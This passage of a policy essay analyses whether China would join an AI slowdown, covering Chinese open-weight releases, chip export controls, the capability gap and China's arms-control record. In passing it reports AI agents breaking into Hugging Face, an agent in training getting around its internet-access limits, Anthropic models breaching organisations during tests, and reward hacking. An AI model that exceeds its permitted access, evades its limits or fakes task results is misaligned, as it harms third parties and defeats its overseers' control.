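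Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected", though it must have expected some improvement because it had trained the model to find security flaws. The model also became much better at turning those flaws into working attacks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests this skill, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) dates GLM-5.2 to June, and Z.ai achieved the higher score in about two months by giving the same base model more training.

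The delay probably cost Z.ai very little. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that customers could already use the model through subscriptions costing $18 to $168 a month, or connect their own software to it for a fee. Waiting may have helped sales, because once weights are public, any company with enough chips can host the model and compete with its maker. The delay gave Z.ai two weeks without that competition. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, apparently before the two weeks ended.

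Z.ai may have had the government in mind too. It had joined Alibaba and ByteDance at the Commerce Ministry's meeting on export restrictions, where the options went as far as barring public release, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026), which cites Reuters. A company that had just attended that meeting would want to show that it could manage a release responsibly. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of safety concerns, though those concerns may still have been sincere.

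Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3. Anthropic tested the model after its release and concluded that it had crossed an important threshold in hacking ability. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company would not offer to the public, succeeded in 56.

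The smaller Flash model was also dangerous when skilled people used it. Anthropic gave it public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working attack on Chrome. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed, so it stands to benefit from such findings. But Z.ai's own scores also show a large jump in hacking ability.

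The safeguards may have lost Z.ai some goodwill. In a complaint on the model's Hugging Face page titled *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, GrizzlyBear5678 wrote that the safeguards went too far and sometimes made work impossible. But one complaint is weak evidence of lost business, and the page showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

The two-week delay affected only the publication of the weights. Z.ai could train its next model while its partners tested this one, so the delay did not require it to develop AI more slowly.

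### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is hard to reconcile with caution, because the developer can no longer switch the model off or tighten its limits. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that developers publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce the risks.

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model. The model's Hugging Face page soon listed 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. Anthropic altered a copy so that it refused fewer requests but could still do most of its normal work.

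Moonshot took a similar risk in July with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The model ranked behind only two Claude models on the Vals Index, a comparison of AI systems, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power. No safety concern is known to have made it turn customers away. Scientific American reported that the company still planned to publish the model's weights within about a week.

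Moonshot could argue that Kimi K3 wasn't dangerous enough to withhold. American and British government testers gave it 41 hacking tasks in July, and it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious result. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. K3's results were reassuring for only a few weeks, because GLM-5.3 was much better at attacks and anyone could soon download it too.

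Publishing weights also helps defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models' safeguards had made them refuse to help. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or highly severe. A Chinese developer could therefore sincerely believe that publishing its weights makes the world safer. But it would have difficulty joining a slowdown that required it to withdraw a model, because people would keep using and improving the copies.

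Concordia AI reported two other safety measures in October. Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for offensive hacking, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had created a new safety department. Moonshot could lose some customers over its restriction, but a limit on its own service wouldn't affect downloaded copies of Kimi, and people may be able to remove a limit built into the weights. ByteDance can easily afford another department. The department would be better evidence of restraint if its staff could stop a release or a training run over the objections of the people selling the product.

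Some safety work does a company no commercial harm in the long run because it also improves the product. DeepSeek and Z.ai have both tried to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in training without properly doing the task. A coding assistant that fakes its results is bad for business, so a company racing ahead would want to solve this problem as much as a cautious one would.

Beijing has so far tolerated the open release of model weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. Open models also win China users and goodwill abroad. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect Beijing to move towards free release of basic models, security reviews for frontier models and a ban on exporting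 the most sensitive ones. If a company delayed releasing its weights under such rules, the delay would be better evidence of the government's intentions than of the company's.

### What Chinese developers say about slowing down

Chinese developers released 16 models in one month while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. A release can be a smaller or retrained version of an existing model, so the number is less dramatic than it sounds, but it doesn't suggest that the companies were holding back.

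The same report describes a DeepSeek engineer who rejected pacing because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. His view is not the company's official position. He objected to who would benefit from a slowdown, so he might accept one that didn't leave two American companies in charge. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to agree with him, since it built its following on models that anyone can download.

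OhmyNews quotes Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, as saying that if a model hasn't reached true artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level ability across most tasks, the safety under discussion may still be a low-level problem. Z.ai, where he leads research, delayed GLM-5.3 for safety, so he evidently thinks some present dangers deserve attention. But a developer who expects the important safety questions to come only with AGI has little reason to slow down before then.

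Z.ai raised $5 billion at about the time of the American calls for a slowdown. The money is for its next GLM models, computing infrastructure and a system that would learn entirely by itself. Such a system is close to what many American researchers fear most. Investors who have paid for faster progress would be unlikely to welcome a voluntary pause.

Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, attributes the lack of alarm to Chinese companies' belief that AI is still far from being able to escape human control. They are also trying to build AI that improves itself, but they think this danger is distant because they have less computing power and progress more slowly. Their founders don't warn that AI could end humanity, as some of their American counterparts have, and are trying to speed up to close the gap with the United States. If Chan is right, the companies' attitude could change as their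 models improve, so their current attitude is a poor guide to how they would behave if they thought the danger was close.

### Pauses at American laboratories

American companies have gone further, but mostly after their own systems caused trouble. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused some training for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models that involved tool use. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

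OpenAI's pause in August lasted as long as Z.ai's delay, but it was a much greater sacrifice because it stopped training. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, incidents like the Hugging Face attack also prompted the wider American calls for a slowdown. The American companies did not slow down while everything seemed to be going well, so it would be unfair to read much into Chinese companies not doing so either.

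Chinese commentators doubt that American AI companies have slowed down. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its work, and lists the company's huge purchases of computing power. The criticism has some merit, because a company can suspend a few risky training methods and still improve its models as fast as before.

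The comparison is also uneven because the public knows much more about the American accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of theirs. A Chinese company whose agents attacked someone else's servers wouldn't have to tell the public. If it then stopped training for a month to investigate, people outside the company and the government might never hear about it.

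## What China would gain or lose by slowing down

China is several months behind the United States in frontier AI. A slowdown that preserved that gap would delay China's chance to catch up, while one that stopped both countries at the same level of ability would let it catch up. Beijing therefore has reason to care about the terms of a slowdown at least as much as about whether to slow down. The value of those terms to China depends on how far behind it is and how it has kept up so far.

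### How far behind China is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. McGuire put the gap at eight months in the spring of 2026. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of about seven months from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, across dozens of tests. Epoch AI's figure for open models is four months, and the UK AI Security Institute's figure for cyber tasks is four to seven.

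These estimates differ partly because they compare different things. A figure for open models leaves out closed Chinese models and may include open ones from other countries. A figure for hacking may not hold for other skills. The estimates also depend on when a model is counted as available. Epoch AI counts from public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before that. Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, for a total of about nine months.

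Some widely reported figures measure the gap in scores instead of time, which makes it look much smaller. MeriTalk reported that Stanford's AI Index put the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which had found a gap of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) claimed a gap of around 3%.

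A small difference in test scores can represent a long time. Suppose the best American model scores 93 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 90, about 3% lower. If the last questions are the hardest, American models may have needed seven months to climb from 90 to 93, which would put the Chinese model seven months behind. A new test with harder questions would spread the scores out again, even if neither model changed.

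Perceptions can also change within weeks. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) after Kimi K3 came out in July. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* warned that the gap could reach nine months. On an index that combines many tests, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47, although a recent change in the index's method had slightly lowered Chinese scores. A gap of about eight months is a reasonable assumption for working out China's incentives, but the estimate is too uncertain for a treaty to depend on the exact number.

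### Chips at home and abroad

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than China's computing power would suggest. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the leading US companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese rivals, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. That puts the Chinese companies at about 6% of the US level. McGuire's figure of 2% is lower, probably because he counts only the computing power that China produces itself.

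China's own chips are improving but are still well behind. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) relays Chinese practitioners' view that Huawei's AI chips trail the best foreign ones by about two generations. Huawei tries to compensate by linking as many as 8,192 chips into one system, which suits training better than serving customers cheaply. Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, but most frontier training still relied on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which Chinese companies used through partners outside China.

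The US has both tightened and loosened its controls on these chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the US would consider sales of Nvidia's H200, an older chip than Blackwell, case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). One of the conditions limits shipments to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

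In November the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued a rule on the chips that Chinese companies rent. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule counts linked data centres together and can also cover chips already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

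The rule took effect on 19 November. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned customers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Officials will review applications case by case, so it isn't a complete ban (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

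The limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A rough calculation shows how little that is for a frontier developer. The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. With 16-bit operations, 12 million units allow 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Training rarely uses chips at full speed, so assume 40%:

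(2 × 10²⁵ operations) ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷ per second) ≈ 67 million seconds, or about two years.

The numerator is the training compute of the largest Chinese models released by October. With 8-bit operations, the training run would take about a year, which is still far too long for a company that releases several models a year. Without a licence, a Chinese company could rent enough computing power for small experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly enough to compete.

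The restrictions may already be having an effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that data centres in Asia had spare capacity. The report came about a week after the rule took effect, so earlier pressure on the data centres may also have contributed. If the controls hold and Beijing does not agree to a joint slowdown, China would slow down alone.

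### How much China gains by copying

IFP tries to explain why the United States' sixteenfold advantage in compute hasn't produced a larger lead. It calculates from the historical link between compute and capability that the United States should be about 13 months ahead, and estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk notes that there is little evidence for the second figure.

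ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind someone to save effort. Chinese companies can copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, read about promising methods, or buy training data a few months later for a fraction of the original price. This help includes both theft and ordinary learning from a competitor. ChinaTalk estimates that China would trail the United States by 13 to 14 months without any of it.

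Anthropic said in February that Chinese developers had made about 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation, some 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it attributed another 151 million to Alibaba. Anthropic also argues that Chinese companies have stayed close because of distillation and loopholes in export controls. It competes with these companies and wants Washington to act against them, so its account isn't neutral.

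Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* agrees that distillation is serious but doesn't think it fully explains China's progress, because Chinese developers have published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. IFP's estimate is compatible with this. It puts China about 13 months behind without distillation, and getting even that close would have required a lot of progress by other means.

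American companies are making copying harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90% to 99% cut in the data that distillers collect, but it expects attackers to find ways around its defences. But a customer who uses a model to write software still sees the code and many of the steps the model took. Chinese developers can train on both and check the results by running the code.

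### Wide use or superintelligence

Many observers think Beijing wants AI in factories and hospitals more than it wants superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. China's main economic plan for AI, "AI Plus", supports this view. The plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, covers fields from science to public services and aims for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

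China would lose less from a limit on training if its goal is wide use of AI. It could keep installing existing models for years and still get many of the benefits. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that Chinese manufacturers collect data as they use AI, and that developers can use the data to improve their models. Beijing lets companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets. Export controls on training chips do little to stop this collection and use of data, and a cap on frontier training wouldn't either.

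Chinese developers seem to define success more modestly than Silicon Valley does. Graylin found in Shanghai that they define artificial general intelligence as being "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. In the same collection, Kristy Loke argues that Xi, by emphasizing openness, implicitly rejects the idea of a race in which a lead of a few months decides everything.

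But AI that can do human work can also do AI research, so a company aiming for the Chinese definition could still set off an intelligence explosion. DeepSeek is working on models that handle images as well as text because it considers this a requirement for general intelligence. The state now owns part of DeepSeek, and Graylin reports that the state is expected to underwrite the company's long-term success. Z.ai raised billions for a system that would learn by itself, and the minister of state security wants a "systemic leap" in capability.

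Chinese conduct abroad also points to frontier ambitions. A company that only wanted to automate factories wouldn't need thousands of Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia or millions of answers from Claude. This suggests a government that puts wide use of AI first but still wants to reach the frontier. Such a government might accept slower training if it could keep buying chips to run its models, but it would resist a limit on all AI chips because that would hold back AI Plus as well as frontier development.

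Some Chinese companies might welcome a joint limit because it would spare them some of the cost of training. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that pressure to raise money pushes companies to release products that show growth, but can also force them to postpone or shrink a training run. Investors who paid for growth might object to a limit.

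### What each kind of slowdown does to the gap

The example in the table shows why the terms matter so much. It covers one year and assumes that the leader starts eight months ahead and that both countries would normally advance at the same speed. A "month of progress" is what either country achieves in one month at that speed.

| Terms | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap after a year |
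|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows | 12 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Only the leader halves its pace | 6 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| Both halve their pace | 6 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Both accept a ceiling at the leader's present level | 0 | 8 months | 0 |
| Both accept a ceiling four months above that level | 4 months | 12 months | 0 |

The country that is behind does best if both face the same ceiling, or if the leader slows alone. The leader should prefer that both slow at the same rate, which preserves its whole lead. Each could sincerely call its preference fair, since a ceiling sets the same limit for both countries and slowing at the same rate requires the same sacrifice from both.

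Slowing down at the same rate as the leader also prolongs the follower's disadvantage. When both work at half speed, the follower needs sixteen months to reach the leader's present position instead of eight. Suppose the leader, at full speed, is a year away from a model that could break into the follower's military networks. The follower would match that model eight months after it arrived. At half speed, the model would arrive in two years, and the follower would need another sixteen months to match it. Beijing would have an extra year to strengthen its defences, but would then depend on them for eight months longer.

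A ceiling is hard for the leader to accept because the agreement could end. If it collapsed after a year, the two countries would start level, and the leader would have given up its eight-month lead for no lasting benefit. With a higher ceiling, the follower would still catch up, but later.

The evidence on copying suggests that the follower's progress depends on the leader's, but the example treats the two as independent. Let *c* be the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying, and assume that this part slows in proportion to the leader. If only the leader halves its pace, the follower advances 12 − 6*c* months in a year, and the gap at the end of the year is 2 + 6*c* months. An independent follower cuts the gap from eight months to two. One that gets half its progress from copying cuts it to five, and one that copies everything stays eight months behind.

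Copying would therefore make an American slowdown less useful to China, though perhaps not immediately, since Chinese developers could keep learning for a while from existing American models. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down on its own without necessarily losing its lead. Delaying model releases could have a similar effect. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it.

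Judging by IFP's figures, the leader would also probably lose less of its lead by cutting compute than many people assume. IFP expects a sixteenfold compute advantage to produce a 13-month lead. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their compute, their lead would eventually shrink by about three months. This is a rough average over past models, and it might not hold if AI systems begin to do most of the research.

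tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down, and separate what China can do alone from what it takes from American companies. They want US companies to be able to slow down together even without a deal with China. Blocking distillation helps with that plan by enlarging the lead. Starting from a 13-month gap with no copying at all, the leader could halve its pace for a year and still be seven months ahead.

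All this weakens the case for Beijing to stay out of a slowdown. If China can't gain much while America slows, it gives up less by slowing too. But to be persuaded by this, Chinese leaders would have to accept an American estimate of how much their companies copy, and the companies deny much of the copying.

### When disaster matters more than defeat

These calculations assume that each country cares only about its position. Fear of losing control of AI can change the answer. Suppose the United States has already agreed to slow down and China is deciding whether to join. Racing would bring China an advantage worth 10 units, but would raise the chance of a catastrophe that does it 200 units of harm. If racing adds two percentage points to that chance, the expected loss is 4 units and China should race. If it adds ten, the expected loss is 20 units and China should slow down, even if nobody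 would punish it for racing.

Slowing down may not be worthwhile for China if the United States keeps racing. China's restraint would then lower the danger only a little, because an American system could still escape human control, and China would fall further behind. A government in this position would slow down only if the other side did too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side needs to be confident that the other will cooperate. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

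MIRI and McGuire disagree partly about which of these games Beijing thinks it is playing. Graylin, whose impressions from Shanghai support McGuire's view, reports that loss of control was largely absent from companies' priorities and that regulators were unlikely to take up proposals about it. Paul Triolo attended the same conference and called Xi's words on safety "groundbreaking", but that remark was about Xi, whereas Graylin was describing the companies and regulators who would carry out a slowdown. Those companies and regulators seem less worried than the researchers and perhaps the leadership, so Beijing probably puts the added risk nearer two points than ten at present, though an accident could change that quickly.

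Published models of AI races support a similar point about fear, but they give less support to ceilings. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, and more safety means less speed. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team would mind a rival winning safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

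Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then also its chance of a good result. It holds back as long as

*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70%. Either doubling the lead to 0.6 or halving the enmity to 0.5 cuts that chance to 40%.

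The first of those remedies resembles McGuire's plan, and the second is what advocates of dialogue hope for. The model also suggests why Americans might fear a temporary ceiling. Once the follower has caught up, *d* is zero, and if the race resumes between hostile rivals, neither can be at all cautious without risking defeat. But in the model one winner takes the whole prize and the teams can't make agreements, so it can't show whether an agreement would hold.

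The case for slowing down also depends on how soon someone might win the race. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, found that when the prize is close, developers who ignore safety tend to win, which leaves everyone else worse off. When it is distant, limits on risk-taking can do more harm than good. Many American researchers think general intelligence is close, while Chinese developers more often describe it as a long-term goal. The two groups could therefore accept the paper's findings and still disagree about whether to slow down now.

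### What Washington offers

No American proposal yet matches any of the joint options in the table. The best-known proposal, from Amodei, would have democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as wanting that lead to be "as large as possible", which is why he also wants to keep chips from China. On the assumed figures, an eight-month lead would let American companies work at half speed for sixteen months before an independent China caught up.

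This is a coherent plan for slowing down without China's consent, but a poor offer to China. It relies on the American lead to make caution possible, and Beijing wants to eliminate that lead. The lead Americans consider sufficient may also keep growing. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that Americans often count Chinese strengths that matter little for frontier AI, so they may feel threatened however large the measured gap becomes. Beijing could reasonably ask whether the United States would ever slow down.

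Trump rejects both the slowdown and the sharing of chips. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The day after the meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. Congress is no more sympathetic to Beijing. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised the November rule as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race".

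China's Commerce Ministry said the US rule restricting remote access to advanced chips departed from the consensus between the two countries' leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The dispute gives practical importance to Lizzi Lee's question about what safety cooperation means to Beijing while Washington withholds compute. Incident alerts and talks about testing methods can go ahead because they need few chips. A joint limit on training is harder because export controls already slow China.

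The controls could still make a joint slowdown more attractive to China. Suppose they cut China's pace by a quarter. Without an agreement, the leader makes twelve months of progress in a year and China makes nine, so the gap grows from eight months to eleven. If both agree to work at half speed, China can still reach that speed with the chips it has, and the gap stays at eight months, three fewer than without the agreement. This supports McGuire's view that pressure could make Beijing more willing to agree, and the argument doesn't depend on a two-year lead.

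If the limits on AI ended but the chip controls stayed, the gap would start to grow again, so Beijing would want some promise about chips before it agreed to slow down. It might also expect its own chips to improve enough to make the controls irrelevant. According to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), chip controls were absent from the May summit partly because China was pushing for self-sufficiency and felt less urgency about getting relief. But Chinese contacts told Graylin that China was about five years from having its own usable machines for making the most advanced chips.

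Several Chinese companies answer Lee's question by asking for more compute. They told Graylin that Washington would make more compute available if safety were a real American priority, because a developer short of chips is more likely to test its models less thoroughly. That is plausible, but a developer with more chips could also use all of them to build a stronger model. An agreement would have to reserve some chips for testing, and American officials would need a way to verify that the company had used them for testing.

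The request Graylin heard most often from Chinese contacts was for Washington to remove companies such as Alibaba and Tencent from its sanctions and export-control lists, not for chips. Graylin suggests a conditional trial with a few companies that do no sensitive work. Washington could put them back on the list if Beijing gave nothing in return. It could therefore find out, with fairly little risk, what Beijing would trade for a concession. Washington would learn more about the prospects for a slowdown if it asked for something that affects training, such as a register of large runs, and not only for another round of talks.

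## China's record on arms control and the problem of checking an AI limit

McGuire, who handled arms control with Russia at the State Department before working on AI, doubts that China would keep an agreement to limit its AI and thinks nobody could verify one. He calls China's record on arms control commitments poor but doesn't name one that it broke. Its record on five earlier agreements is more mixed. China has generally complied better when outsiders could inspect or measure its actions than when the only check was American intelligence. A limit on AI training would fall between these two cases, because inspectors could watch known data centres closely but might not find hidden ones.

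### The nuclear test ban

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, in September 1996, two months after its 45th and last acknowledged test. The United States had conducted more than a thousand tests, so the ban preserved a large American advantage in test data. But China had kept testing during the negotiations, and analysts generally think that by the time it signed, its last tests had given it the smaller warheads it wanted.

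Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and both rely on voluntary testing moratoriums, as The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes. The treaty therefore isn't in force, and nobody can use the on-site inspections it provides for.

That gap became important in February 2026, when a senior State Department official accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, explains the alleged method, decoupling, in which a country sets off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. In rock like that at China's test site, decoupling might reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton explosion would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons, far below the roughly 500 tons at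 which the international monitoring network reliably detects explosions.

The network had recorded two very small tremors that day, twelve seconds apart, but its operators couldn't tell what caused them. Norway's seismological institute said it couldn't confirm or refute the claim. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test. China called the accusation a groundless pretext for new American tests, which Trump had announced the previous October. PISM (2026), a Polish foreign policy institute, suspects that American intelligence had high confidence in its sources, but thinks the lack of on-site inspections makes the dispute hard to settle.

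The case therefore doesn't establish whether China cheated or complied. Of the five cases, it is the most similar to a limit on AI training, because it involves a restriction on developing a technology and a small enough breach may leave no clear trace.

### Chemical weapons

China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The convention requires members to destroy their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and to let international inspectors into commercial factories that handle certain chemicals. China declared former weapons plants and has since hosted hundreds of inspections. It gave up little military strength, since it already had nuclear weapons. It also benefited because the convention obliges Japan to clear up the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

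The State Department says it can't certify that China complies with the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because of Chinese research on drugs and toxins that could serve as weapons. The convention's strongest tool for checking compliance is the "challenge inspection", which any member can demand at short notice for any site in another member country. That country has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

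China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that Beijing will let foreign inspectors into Chinese companies under rules that apply to everyone. Chemical factories, like data centres, do mostly legitimate work and have trade secrets to protect. However, China's leaders may expect data centres, unlike chemical plants, to decide which country leads the world.

### Missile exports and commercial hacking

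McGuire's claim fits China's missile exports best. In the early 1990s China was new to the arms trade and had no part in writing the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to restrict missile sales. In 1992 China promised the United States that it would follow the regime's guidelines, and the United States lifted sanctions. American intelligence agencies later concluded that China had supplied M-11 missiles to Pakistan. The United States imposed new sanctions in 1993, which led China to make a firmer promise in 1994, and the United States then lifted those sanctions too.

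In 2000 China promised not to help any country build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In return, the United States waived penalties for past sales and agreed to resume licensing American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. Within a year, it sanctioned a Chinese company for breaking that promise. China published export regulations in 2002. Sales of complete missiles became rarer, but the United States continued to accuse Chinese companies of selling parts. No inspectors could check compliance, so the United States relied on its own intelligence, much of which China disputed.

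The 2015 agreement on hacking had the same weakness. Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, or knowingly support such theft. Chinese hackers were among the most active in the world, and Washington had charged five Chinese military officers and prepared sanctions. The security company FireEye reported a steep fall in Chinese intrusions in 2016, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and may have wanted tighter control of their hackers anyway. By late 2018 American officials said that China was breaking its promise, and prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

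Even an honest observer would have struggled to judge compliance with that agreement, because it allowed spying for national security. The same intrusion into an aircraft manufacturer could be allowed or banned depending on who later used the files. A limit on AI would have a similar problem if it let a company run a large computer for one purpose but not another.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China joined in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to create a fund for developing ones. China received more from the fund than any other country and had ten extra years to meet the early deadlines. It ended almost all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 2007, ahead of schedule.

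In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Foam manufacturers had apparently gone back to using the cheap, banned chemical. Beijing cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The central government seems to have wanted to comply, but for years it failed to notice or stop companies that didn't.

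Limiting AI is harder than limiting CFCs for two reasons. Manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs, but a country that stops training stronger models has no equivalent substitute. Other countries' instruments can also detect banned gases that drift across borders, whereas a training run's heat and electricity use don't reveal what its chips are calculating.

### When China accepted limits

| Agreement | China's position at the time | What China received | Could outsiders inspect? |
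|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Far fewer tests than the US, but its own series was finished | The same ban on its rivals | Not until the treaty enters into force |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Little need for the weapons | The same ban on its rivals, and a Japanese clean-up | Yes, including at private factories |
| Missile exports, 1992–2000 | Newcomer outside the suppliers' club | Relief from sanctions, and satellite launches | No |
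| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Among the most active hackers | Escape from threatened sanctions | No |
| Ozone, 1991 | Developing country with a growing industry | Money and extra time | Partly, through reports and air measurements |

China did not accept an immediate, equal freeze in any of these cases while it was behind in a technology it considered decisive. It refused one in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China denounced the treaty as an attempt by the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, and tested its first bomb the next year. It still declines to negotiate over the size of its nuclear arsenal until the United States and Russia cut theirs towards its level.

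Chinese military writers give a reason for this. McGuire cites leading strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Their views suggest China would reject a freeze on AI now, when it is several months behind.

The ozone agreement suggests how China might accept limits before it has caught up. China joined as a poorer country with a growing industry because it got a later deadline and help with the cost. An AI agreement could similarly set a ceiling that China had time to reach, or offer it access to chips for uses other than frontier training. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and Washington has so far tried to withhold chips from China.

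### Does China need its own Cuban Missile Crisis?

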